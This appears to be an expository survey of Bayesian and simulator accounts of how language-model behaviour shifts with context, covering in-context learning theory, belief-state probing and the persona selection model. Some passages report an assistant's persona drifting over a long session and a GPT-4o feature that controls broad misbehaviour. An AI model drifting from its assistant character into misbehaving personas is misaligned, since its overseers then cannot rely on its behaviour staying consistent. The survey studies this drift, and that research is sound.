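# Bayesian and simulator accounts of how language model behaviour changes as context accumulates

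## How a language model's behaviour depends on its context

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text will continue. Its behaviour can change a good deal during one conversation without any retraining. For example, when a user in a fresh chat asks a coding assistant for its favourite programming language, it replies that it has no preferences. After a long working session, the same model may answer "Python" and give reasons. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this in *CONTEXTECHO* when they asked models such questions using saved copies of real coding sessions. The answers differ because the text before the question is different.

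One family of theories explains such changes as inference. On this view, the text so far is evidence about a latent variable, a fact that the text does not state directly, such as which task is under way or what sort of character is speaking, and the model's next words reflect an updated estimate of that fact.

### Prediction with fixed weights

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next:

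$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Software then draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. A reply is a long series of such draws. The finished reply stays in the text and becomes part of the input for the next reply. The context is all the text the model's predictions depend on at a given moment: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the output of any tools it has used.

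A model's weights are the numbers that turn a context into probabilities for the next token. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion of them. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights over an enormous body of text so that the model gives high probability to whichever token came next. This produces a general text predictor, which will continue a recipe or a quarrel as readily as it will answer a question. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the historical example, InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations, collected human comparisons between model outputs, and used those preferences as a reward signal for further training. This changed the weights but not the architecture. The helpful and rather impersonal character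 that post-training makes the default is called the Assistant persona. This is the character who says it has no favourite language in a fresh chat.

After training, the weights stop changing. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the parameters of deployed models as "frozen" and adds that most architectures have no editable long-term memory. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that worked examples in a prompt don't change the weights either. Any change in the model's behaviour during a session must therefore come from the context.

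A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from across the context, and a second layer (the MLP) then processes it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning without training* that running such a block with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly different MLP weights. The difference is "low-rank", meaning that it shifts the weights along only a few directions. The stored weights don't change, and the equivalent update disappears when the context does, but the result makes it more reasonable to describe a frozen network as learning.

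The context window, the most text a model can take in at once, limits how much text can have this effect. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, enough for between 10 and 100 worked examples of a typical task. Windows have since grown, and the tasks models are given have become longer. The coding session that the Python answer came from ran to 9,643 agent steps and included six compactions, in which the software replaced earlier context with a summary.

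Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, wrote an instruction, sometimes with solved examples, into GPT-3's context and let the model continue "simply by predicting what comes next". They called this "in-context learning". On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 with the same weights scored 64.3% with the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit.

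Other researchers measure the phenomenon without using a task. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) starts from the observation that tokens late in a text are easier to predict than early ones. Its score compares the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) goes further and counts any case in which context helps prediction in a non-trivial way, including working out what a pronoun refers to, following instructions and playing a role. One of its examples is Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 finding that presenting a translation as the work of a masterful translator gave better results than a simple prompt with solved examples. The masterful-translator prompt described the speaker but didn't demonstrate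 how to translate.

All of these definitions include only improvements, which suits the study of capabilities but excludes the assistant that came to prefer Python. The inference theories need a wider definition, in which in-context learning is any change in a model's behaviour, wanted or not, that its context causes without changing its weights.

### Where the text comes from

The prediction formula above conditions on all the text in the context but has no term for who wrote it. In a long session, that text comes from three sources, and the same sentence can deserve very different weight as evidence depending on its source.

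Some of the text in a model's context comes from people, as instructions, messages or worked examples. This text is evidence in the ordinary sense, but someone chose it. A person can fill a context with examples that all support the same conclusion, even if a typical set of examples would be mixed.

Part of a language model's context is its own earlier output. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem this causes with a game of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. They imagine a model built from records of an expert who was told where the prize was and always opened the right box. The expert's choice is therefore perfect evidence of where the prize is. When the model chooses, it has no information about the prize's location, so it picks each box with probability 1/2. If it then conditions on its own pick as though the expert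 had made it, the probability that the prize is in the chosen box jumps from 1/2 to 1, whichever box it picked. Ortega and his co-authors call this a self-delusion. The model's uninformed choice is not evidence about the prize, so the model should not update on it. They prevent the update by treating the choice as an intervention from outside the model of the expert, which cuts the link from the choice back to the location of the prize.

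The remaining source is tool results, such as the contents of a file, an error message or the output of a test. In the game, they correspond to what is in the opened box. A frog in box 1 shows that the prize is in box 2, no matter who opened box 1 or why. Ortega and colleagues write that one cannot learn from one's own actions, "but only from their effects". A tool result is such an effect, since the model's action brings it about but its content comes from the world.

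How much this matters in practice depends on how much is still unknown. Ortega and colleagues note that in many domains the observations are rich enough to identify the task, so the model's own actions add little further evidence, whether accurate or misleading. A clear instruction to fix a named bug, for example, identifies the task but gives much less information about what sort of character is fixing it.

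### Bayes' rule in log odds

The inference theories all rest on the same arithmetic, which is easiest to see with two possible authors. Suppose a text comes either from a careful author, who makes a factual error in 10% of sentences, or from a careless one, who makes an error in 30%. One author in a thousand is careless, so the prior odds, meaning the odds before reading any of the text, are 1 to 999 that the author is careless. Now suppose every sentence in the text contains an error. The careless author is three times as likely as the careful one to make an error in any given sentence.

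Bayes' rule gives the odds after reading:

$$\frac{P(\text{careless} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{careful} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{careless})}{P(\text{careful})} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{careless})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{careful})}$$

Each sentence multiplies the odds by three, which is the same as adding ln 3, about 1.10, to the log odds. The log odds start at ln(1/999), about −6.91. The probability after taking the evidence into account is called the posterior. In this literature, "belief" need not mean anything more than that probability.

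| Sentences read | Log odds | Probability of the careless author | Chance of a slip in the next sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.91 | 0.1% | 10.0% |
| 2 | −4.71 | 0.9% | 10.2% |
| 4 | −2.51 | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| 5 | −1.41 | 19.6% | 13.9% |
| 6 | −0.32 | 42.2% | 18.4% |
| 7 | 0.78 | 68.6% | 23.7% |
| 8 | 1.88 | 86.8% | 27.4% |
| 10 | 4.08 | 98.3% | 29.7% |

Each sentence carries the same evidence and so raises the log odds by the same amount, but the first raises the probability by a fifth of a percentage point and the seventh raises it by 26 points. This is because a small change in log odds changes a probability p by p(1 − p) times that amount. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.001 when p is one in a thousand and 0.25 at even odds. Steady evidence therefore barely changes the probability at first, then changes it rapidly, then barely changes it again near certainty. Someone who watched only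 the first four sentences might reasonably conclude that the text was having no effect.

If careless authors were a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, the log odds would start at −13.8, and the number of sentences needed to reach even odds would only double, from a little over six to between twelve and thirteen.

The last column of the table is what connects belief to behaviour. A predictor that is unsure who is writing should average over the candidates, weighting each by its posterior:

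$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid \text{text}) \, P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the latent variable, which is the author. Ortega and colleagues point out that when latent variables govern a sequence, predicting each item by conditioning on the ones before it already amounts to Bayesian prediction. A perfect predictor of text by many authors would therefore behave as if it tracked the probability of each author, even if no part of the network computed posteriors. Real networks are imperfect predictors, and post-training pushes them away from pure prediction, so experiments are needed to determine how closely their behaviour matches Bayesian prediction.

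The example also assumes that each sentence provides independent evidence. In general, the ratio for a sentence depends on the sentences before it, and a slip that repeats an earlier one is weaker evidence than a new one.

Nor does real carelessness look like an unbroken run of slips. The careless author writes a clean sentence 70% of the time, and a clean sentence is evidence for the other side: its ratio is 0.7/0.9, which takes 0.25 off the log odds. If the careless author really is writing, the average gain per sentence is 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.15. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two authors, after the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced it in 1951. For distributions P and Q over the same set of possible observations, it is

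$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback–Leibler information* gives the corresponding integral for continuous quantities. In words, it is the average evidence per observation in favour of P over Q when P is in fact the source. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so text from the true source favours that source on average. It is also lopsided. If the careful author is writing, the average evidence for the careful author is about 0.12 per sentence, against 0.15 the other way round.

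At 0.15 per sentence, making up a deficit of 6.91 takes about 45 sentences on average, though the number varies between texts. Seven were enough when each contained a slip. Text that somebody has selected can therefore make up the deficit in far fewer sentences than text an author happens to produce, which is one reason to distinguish between the sources of a context.

### What the inference view has to explain

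Showing that an ideal reader would update in this way does not show that a language model does. It is also unclear what the model infers, if anything. It might be a task, an author or a character. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its context or only recognised patterns it had seen in training, and the inference view leans towards recognition. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveys the Bayesian accounts alongside rival ones that trace in-context learning to circuits that copy earlier sequences, to the fitting of regression functions, or to something like gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment used in training) within a single pass through the network.

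How quickly a model's behaviour changes with context depends on the prior and the evidence each sentence provides. The two-author example used hand-picked values for both. For a real model, we have to measure them, and later examples may well count for less than earlier ones.

The hardest question is whether long deployments behave as the arithmetic predicts. An agent session mixes text from all three sources, the model writes much of that text, and compaction removes part of the record. If evidence for a different character builds up steadily, the assistant that ended by naming Python should have kept disclaiming preferences for a long time and then changed its answer over a fairly short stretch of text.

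## In-context learning as inference about a hidden task

The two-author example assumed that one author wrote the whole text. A prompt made of worked examples breaks that assumption, because someone has pasted together fragments that would rarely follow one another in a natural document. GPT-3 still answered such prompts well. Xie, Liang and colleagues worked out conditions under which ordinary text prediction would produce this ability in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). Much of the later argument about whether in-context learning is "Bayesian" starts from their model.

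### One hidden concept per document

Xie and colleagues imagine a corpus in which every document has a single latent variable, called its concept. One concept might be the short biography, which tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To produce a document, they draw a concept θ from a prior distribution p(θ), then generate the text with a hidden Markov model, a simple random text generator that is always in one of several hidden states (such as "giving a nationality"). At each step it emits a token and moves to another state with fixed probabilities. The concept sets those probabilities, and a reader sees only the tokens.

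A predictor trained on such documents benefits from working out the concept, since it is easier to continue "Albert Einstein was" if the text is known to be a biography. Xie and colleagues assume that training succeeds perfectly, so that the model's probabilities are exactly those of the corpus. What the model does with a prompt is then a matter of probability theory:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\; d\theta$$

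This is the averaging formula from the two-author example, with an integral because there may be a continuum of concepts. If the examples put nearly all of the posterior on one concept, the model has identified a task already in its training data and predicts as though that task were given.

The difficulty is that prompts don't come from the corpus. Xie and colleagues use a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". In a biography, an occupation would usually follow the nationality. In the prompt, another name follows, and the step from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is very unlikely under the biography concept. It might be more likely under some other concept, in which case every join between examples is evidence for the wrong concept. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the standard result about posteriors settling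 on the truth, typically assumes independent observations or data from the model's own distribution, and a prompt satisfies neither assumption.

To see when the right concept wins anyway, let θ* be the concept behind the examples, θ a rival, Sₙ the n examples and x the final question. The average evidence per example for the rival is

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \ln \frac{p(S_n, x \mid \theta)}{p(S_n, x \mid \theta^*)}$$

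and the prompt multiplies the rival's odds against θ* by exp(n·rₙ). If rₙ settles at a negative value, this factor shrinks exponentially and the rival drops out of the average. Most of the proof goes into bounding rₙ. A delimiter between examples, such as a line break, lets Xie and colleagues treat the examples as nearly independent, at the cost of a bounded error for each. Every example then contributes k tokens that favour θ* on average, each by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and some misleading evidence from the joins. The right concept wins if, for every rival,

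$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} KL_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The first error term covers the unnatural starting point of each example, and the second covers the transitions around the delimiter. The left-hand side grows with the length of the example, but the error terms do not. If each token adds 0.3 to the left-hand side on average and the errors total 2, examples need at least seven tokens to guarantee success.

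Under this condition, as the number of examples goes to infinity, the model's most likely answer becomes the most likely answer for the intended task, and no other predictor makes fewer errors. Some rivals may be too similar to θ* to meet the condition, but their predictions are then similar too, and Xie and colleagues prove that the extra error shrinks roughly as 1/k. The theorem covers only the top answer, gives a limit but no rate of convergence, and requires the intended concept to be one of those in the corpus.

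### GINC

To test whether real networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues generated GINC, a small artificial corpus of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, from a uniform mixture of five hidden Markov models. They trained transformers with the GPT-2 design on it, along with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. When they gave the networks prompts with up to 64 examples, accuracy rose with the number of examples and the length of each one, as the theory predicts.

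In-context learning depended on training with a mixture of concepts. A transformer trained on only one concept did no better with more examples in its prompt. Neither did one trained on random text containing every possible transition between tokens, so variety alone wasn't enough. The model trained on the mixture still failed on prompts from five concepts absent from its training corpus.

The size and type of network made a difference that the theory doesn't explain. These are the results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens, with 64 examples of ten tokens each:

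| Network | Loss on held-out text | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

Prompts are unlikely sequences under the corpus distribution, so two networks can make similar predictions on ordinary documents but different ones on prompts. The LSTM predicts the corpus slightly worse than either of the two larger transformers, yet it is far more accurate on prompts. This is a better example than the one Xie and colleagues give, which compares the two transformers with each other. Those predict the corpus equally well, but the difference between them on prompts is within the margin of error. A theory that assumes a perfect fit to the corpus cannot account for such differences.

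Accuracy also depended on the order of the examples. Xie and colleagues tested the 4-layer transformer on all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four examples, and accuracy differed by 10 to 40 points between orders of the same set. Order wouldn't affect a Bayesian predictor if the examples were independent, because their likelihoods could be multiplied in any order. But the examples in a GINC prompt aren't quite independent under the corpus. Reordering them changes which token follows which delimiter, so even a perfect predictor would show some effect of order. The 4-layer transformer was also the worst predictor of the four models. Without the corresponding figure for an exact posterior, it is hard to say whether the spread counts for or against the theory.

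Xie and colleagues also found settings in which models were more accurate with no examples in the prompt than with a few, and accuracy recovered only with more examples. GPT-3 shows the same pattern on some data sets. The researchers guess that the prompt's unnatural format lowers accuracy at first, until the examples provide enough evidence to outweigh it.

### Three claims that share the word "Bayesian"

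The claim that in-context learning is Bayesian can be about the prediction problem, a network's behaviour or its inner workings, and evidence for one version of the claim may not support another.

As a claim about the prediction problem, the Bayesian account is true and needs no experiment. The best predictor of text from a mixture of sources averages the sources' predictions, weighting each by the posterior probability of its source, as in the two-author example. Xie and colleagues' theorem is also a claim about the problem, because it assumes a perfect predictor and derives the consequences of that assumption.

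The claim that in-context learning is Bayesian inference, taken as a claim about behaviour, means that a network's outputs match those of a Bayesian predictor with a stated prior. To test this, a researcher needs a setting where they can calculate the Bayesian predictions, and a rival predictor that would give different ones. The test is weaker if the researcher can choose the prior freely, because a sufficiently flexible prior can fit many different outputs.

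The claim about inner workings is that the network contains quantities that act as posterior probabilities. Outputs alone can't establish this, because different procedures can produce the same outputs. Researchers have to find the posterior in the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads), alter those numbers, and check whether the predictions change accordingly.

### Matching behaviour to a Bayesian predictor

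In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI models on sequences of coin flips. In one task, the model had to judge whether a sequence came from a random process or a non-random algorithm. Each sequence was a short pattern, repeated. With few flips, the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 was confident that the sequence was random, but past a certain length it rapidly became confident that it wasn't. This happened for all nine patterns they tried, although the switch came at different lengths.

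They take the sharpness as a sign of model selection, in which the network acts on whichever hypothesis is currently most probable. They expect model averaging, the rule in Xie and colleagues' formula, to produce a gradual change. Calculating the log odds makes this contrast less clear. A fair coin gives each flip a probability of 1/2 and a known repeating pattern gives it a probability of 1, so each flip adds ln 2, or 0.69, in favour of the pattern. An averaging predictor would stay near its starting point for a while and then move from 10% to 90% within six or seven flips. On a plot that covers dozens of flips, this would also look like a sharp switch. Selection would complete the change in a single flip, so the two accounts differ in the width of the transition. In a companion task, where models had to continue a sequence, text-davinci-003 changed more smoothly on longer patterns and never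 became fully certain, which fits selection poorly.

The same experiments showed that the models' random sequences differed from fair coin flips. When asked to generate flips, text-davinci-003 avoided long runs of heads or tails, as people do. A simple rule that steers the average of the last five flips back towards the target matched its output better than true coin flips did. Calculating what such a model ought to infer therefore requires the model's own likelihoods, which may differ from the textbook ones.

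Bigelow and colleagues warn that few-shot studies usually average over many prompts, and that an average of sharp switches at different points looks like a smooth curve. A model's behaviour could therefore change abruptly within one conversation even though the published curve rises gradually.

Only the company behind a commercial model knows its training data, so outsiders can't calculate the right prior. Training small networks from scratch removes this problem. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a hidden vector **w** of eight numbers, and each example pairs an input **x** with an output y = **w**·**x** + noise. The network sees up to 16 pairs and has to predict the output for a new input.

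During training, **w** always came from a fixed list of M vectors. The best predictor for that list weights each vector by how well it fits the examples so far:

$$\hat{\mathbf w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, \mathbf w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_j \big(y_j - \mathbf w^{(i)} \cdot \mathbf x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Someone who expected any vector at all, with a bell-shaped prior, should instead use ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line to the data while holding the coefficients close to zero:

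$$\hat{\mathbf w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf y$$

where X and **y** collect the inputs and outputs seen so far. Both formulas are Bayesian. They differ only in the prior, and on a vector outside the list they give different answers.

With lists of up to about 64 vectors, the transformers behaved like the first formula and failed on new vectors, much as the GINC transformer failed on new concepts. With longer lists, their behaviour moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors. Beyond it, more training data brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though training rewarded it for using the list. They conclude that Bayesian inference with the training distribution as prior cannot fully explain in-context learning. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith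 and colleagues (2025) also trained transformers on linear functions, but they defined diversity by something other than the number of tasks.

The networks that Raventós and colleagues call non-Bayesian still match a Bayesian formula. Their prior is "wrong" for their training data but more useful than the correct one. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, set out to explain where that prior comes from. They studied regression, classification and drawing balls from urns. For the urns, the memorising predictor averages over the urns that appeared in training. The generalising predictor counts the balls drawn of each colour, starting each count at one. With three possible colours and six reds in ten draws, it gives red a probability of 7/13.

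Their proposal is that a trained network's output is a weighted average of these two predictors, and that training sets the weights by something like Bayes' rule:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{memorising} \mid \text{training})}{P(\text{generalising} \mid \text{training})} = \gamma\, T^{\,1-a}\, \Delta L - \Delta K$$

Here T is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much better memorising fits the training data, and ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The only free parameters are γ, a and a constant inside ΔK. A long list of tasks increases the penalty for memorising, so the simpler predictor dominates at first. Memorising dominates later if its better fit outweighs that penalty.

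With these three constants, the formula closely reproduced the networks' predictions, including for combinations of task diversity and training time that Wurgaft and colleagues had left out of the fit. For regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. The formula also led them to dispute Raventós and colleagues' finding that networks with very diverse training move only towards the generalising solution. In the urn experiments, such networks moved slowly back towards memorising as training went on.

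Wurgaft and colleagues argue that one should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. This makes the Bayesian description easier to defend but also weaker, since a researcher who may add a preference for simplicity to the prior can match more possible results. Their version is less open to this objection because it has few constants and succeeds on conditions outside the fit. Its scope is still narrow, because the settings allow only two serious candidate predictors and the fits cover sequences of the kind seen in training.

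Their formula also doesn't depend on the context, so the balance between memorising and generalising is fixed once training ends, and all the updating during a prompt happens inside the two predictors. Other behavioural tests examine that updating directly, by fitting learning curves or by checking the martingale property, which requires a forecaster's expected future belief to equal its present one.

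### Looking for the posterior inside the network

A process that repeats 0, 1 and then a random digit shows what researchers look for in the activations. Its hidden state records which of the three steps comes next. A reader who knows the process but starts at an unknown point should hold these beliefs:

| Digits read | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
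|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each row of beliefs is a belief state, the posterior over the hidden states. The chance that the next digit is 0 is the same after "1, 0" as after "0, 1", but the belief states differ, and so do the forecasts for later digits. After "0, 1", for example, the digit after next is certain to be 0. A network that tracked the posterior would distinguish the two cases, whereas one that tracked only next-token probabilities would not.

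Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, introduced their work with this process and ran experiments on more complex ones. They trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models with three to five states, calculated the correct belief state for every input, and fitted a linear map from the activations to the beliefs. For one process, the possible belief states form an intricate fractal when plotted, and the map recovered it from the activations. When the researchers shuffled which belief was paired with which input, the fractal no longer appeared, so it was not an artifact of the fitting method.

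Their most telling result came from a process in which many different belief states lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but followed distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network was keeping information that doesn't help predict the next token but does help predict later ones. Shai and colleagues note that they found the belief states represented in the network but didn't test whether it computes them by Bayesian updating.

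Those networks had been trained only on the process being studied. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six existing language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families 20,000-letter sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Thirty of the 40 were designed for the study, so they are unlikely to have been in the language models' training data. Predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From that point, linear maps recovered the belief states well, with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

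Balcells and colleagues also intervened on the activations. Changes consistent with the correct belief left predictions about as good as before, while substituting an unrelated belief made them much worse. This is the kind of evidence needed to support the claim about inner workings, and it comes from general-purpose models. However, the researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, and even then the outputs of Qwen3.5-9B were typically only as accurate as those of a predictor that uses the last three to five letters. The activations seemed to hold better information than the outputs reflected.

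This experiment also measured a different kind of inference from the one that matters for long conversations. Balcells and colleagues distinguish inferring which process is producing the text from tracking that process's current state. The task in Xie and colleagues' theory, or the character in a conversation, corresponds to the process. The experiment's probes measured beliefs about the state, at positions where the model had presumably already settled on a process.

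Natural text is harder still to study, because nobody can write down its true latent variables. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added one himself. He had a language model write ordinary prose while he pushed its activations in one of eight directions at every token. A hidden variable set the direction, which stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average and then changed to a neighbouring one on a ring. He then trained a small transformer on the text and compared its activations with the posterior of an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up.

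A linear map from the activations accounted for 49% of the variance in that posterior. The same kind of map accounted for 41% on the same documents when applied to a second transformer, trained on text in which the variable jumped at random instead of moving round the ring. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current direction, and only the remaining eight points come from having learned how the variable moves. Each token carried so little evidence (0.05 to 0.1 on the natural-log scale) that even the ideal observer identified the direction only 76% of the time, compared with 58% for the transformer. The result is modest and comes from one small model, but it involves prose and a variable that changes partway through the text.

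*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) looks for the same kind of structure in large models and finds that their internal representations move smoothly as a prompt supplies more evidence. It explicitly does not claim that these models compute true posteriors for natural language. For a real conversation, there is not yet a correct posterior to compare the activations with.

### Examples with wrong labels

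*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that replacing the correct labels in worked examples with random ones barely reduced performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. A glowing film review, for instance, might be labelled "negative". If a model infers the task from the examples, random labels should make its answers worse, but the effect was small across 12 models, including GPT-3. Performance depended more on whether the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format.

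The Bayesian reply is that labels are only part of the evidence about the task. In Xie and colleagues' derivation, every token of an example is evidence, including those in the input. A list of film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", is strong evidence that the task is sentiment classification whether or not the labels are right, and leaves uncertain only how the labels relate to the reviews.

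Suppose that labels are right 90% of the time under the ordinary task and wrong 90% of the time under a reversed task. Each right label then adds 2.2 to the log odds of the ordinary task over the reversed one, and each wrong label subtracts 2.2. Random labels cancel out on average, leaving the prior odds, which favour the ordinary task because reversed labelling is rare in real text.

An ideal reader would also consider a third possibility, that the labels are coin flips. Random labels favour this over the ordinary task by about 0.5 nats per example, so 20 of them would overcome prior odds of 20,000 to 1. The reader would become less confident but hardly less accurate, because the coin-flip hypothesis gives both labels equal probability and any weight left on the ordinary task still favours the correct one. Min and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible both with a model that ignores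 the labels and with one that draws ideal inferences from them.

Labels that are consistently wrong are a better test. Each one lowers the log odds of the ordinary task by 2.2, so five are enough to overturn prior odds of 10,000 to 1. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in this way for models from the GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex and PaLM families. Small models largely ignored the flipped labels and answered according to the ordinary meaning of the words, while large models gave the reversed answers.

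So the large models do use the relation between inputs and labels, as the inference view requires. The small models may give the reversed task almost no prior weight, or they may extract too little evidence from each label, and their answers would look the same in either case. Wei and colleagues also tested models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training. It improved the models' ability to learn new labellings from examples, but it increased their reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings more.

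## Simulators, characters and the choice of a persona

A model given a list of labelled film reviews can infer the rule that connects reviews to labels. Such a rule does not explain why the coding assistant came to prefer Python. Its task was still software engineering, and the question about a favourite language had no bearing on that task. The kind of speaker who answered had changed, so an inference theory of this case needs a latent variable for the speaker.

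### Rules and the characters that follow them

In 2022, a pseudonymous writer, janus, published an essay called "Simulators" on the forum LessWrong. Writers on AI risk had often sorted future systems into agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions and tools that carry out instructions. A text predictor fits none of these categories well, and janus compared it to the laws of physics. Those laws apply everywhere and have no goals, though some things that obey them, such as foxes, do. In this comparison, the text so far is the state of a small world, the model is the rule for moving from one state to the next, and generating tokens one at a time runs the world forward. Janus called the model a simulator and the things that appear in the text simulacra.

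When a language model writes a detective story, the same weights produce the murderer's lies and the witness's honest answers. The dishonesty is the murderer's, so whether "the model" is honest depends on which character is speaking. In janus's comparison of a language model to a simulator, the world that evolves is the text. Some readers took janus to mean that the network contains a picture of the physical world and steps it forward in time, but the comparison doesn't require this.

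Jacob Andreas reached a similar position in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). People write for reasons, so predicting someone's next words well depends on inferring what that person believes and wants. Andreas argued that models trained only on text can learn to infer these beliefs and desires and use them in prediction. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds applied the idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They recommended describing a chatbot's behaviour as role play, which lets people use everyday words like "wants" for the character without claiming that the network wants anything.

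A persona, unlike a task, affects behaviour across unrelated subjects. A cautious accountant is cautious when filing a tax return and probably also when planning a holiday, while people of every temperament file tax returns. When a task ends, evidence about it stops mattering, but evidence about the persona still applies. An experiment can therefore distinguish the two by changing the evidence in one subject and checking whether behaviour changes in an unrelated one.

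### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) developed this picture into a theory of AI assistants. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they claim credit only for naming the idea and reviewing the evidence, not for the idea itself. In their account, pretraining gives a model a distribution over personas, drawn from the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Post-training then narrows this distribution for one character, the Assistant. Each training example, an input paired with a response, adds weight to the personas that would have given that response and takes weight from the others. The result is still a distribution, so the context of a conversation can shift it further.

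*R²A* (2026) gives a formula that connects this to the Bayesian account. With z for the persona and the persona's description counted as part of the context, it reads

$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{context}) = \int \underbrace{P(z \mid \text{context})}_{\text{selection}} \; \underbrace{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{context}, z)}_{\text{realization}} \; dz$$

This is the averaging formula from the two-author example, with personas in place of authors. It describes behaviour and does not require the network to have separate parts for the two factors.

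The second factor matters when a model makes a mistake that no person would make. Some models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 while solving hard mathematical problems elsewhere. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to poor realization. In the same way, a character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the author got it wrong, but the speaker is still a character. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because almost any behaviour that seems unlike a person's can be attributed to poor realization.

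Pretraining does seem to supply the raw material for personas. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four traits through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published intermediate versions. For each trait, they had the model write as a character with the trait and as a character with the opposite trait, then subtracted the second set's average activations from the first's. The result is called a persona vector, and adding it to the model's activations as it writes strengthens the trait. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. "Evil" reached full strength early, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early in pretraining also worked on the finished, post-trained model, which suggests that post-training adjusts how strongly a model expresses these traits rather than creating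 them. Results were qualitatively similar in one other model, Apertus-8B.

Other evidence from inside networks also suggests that post-trained models reuse features learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who in 2025 found a feature inside GPT-4o that controls broad misbehaviour and also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents. They also cite work on the Assistant Axis, a direction in the activations that marks Assistant-like characters and exists before post-training. In one comparison, under 1% of the features examined were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

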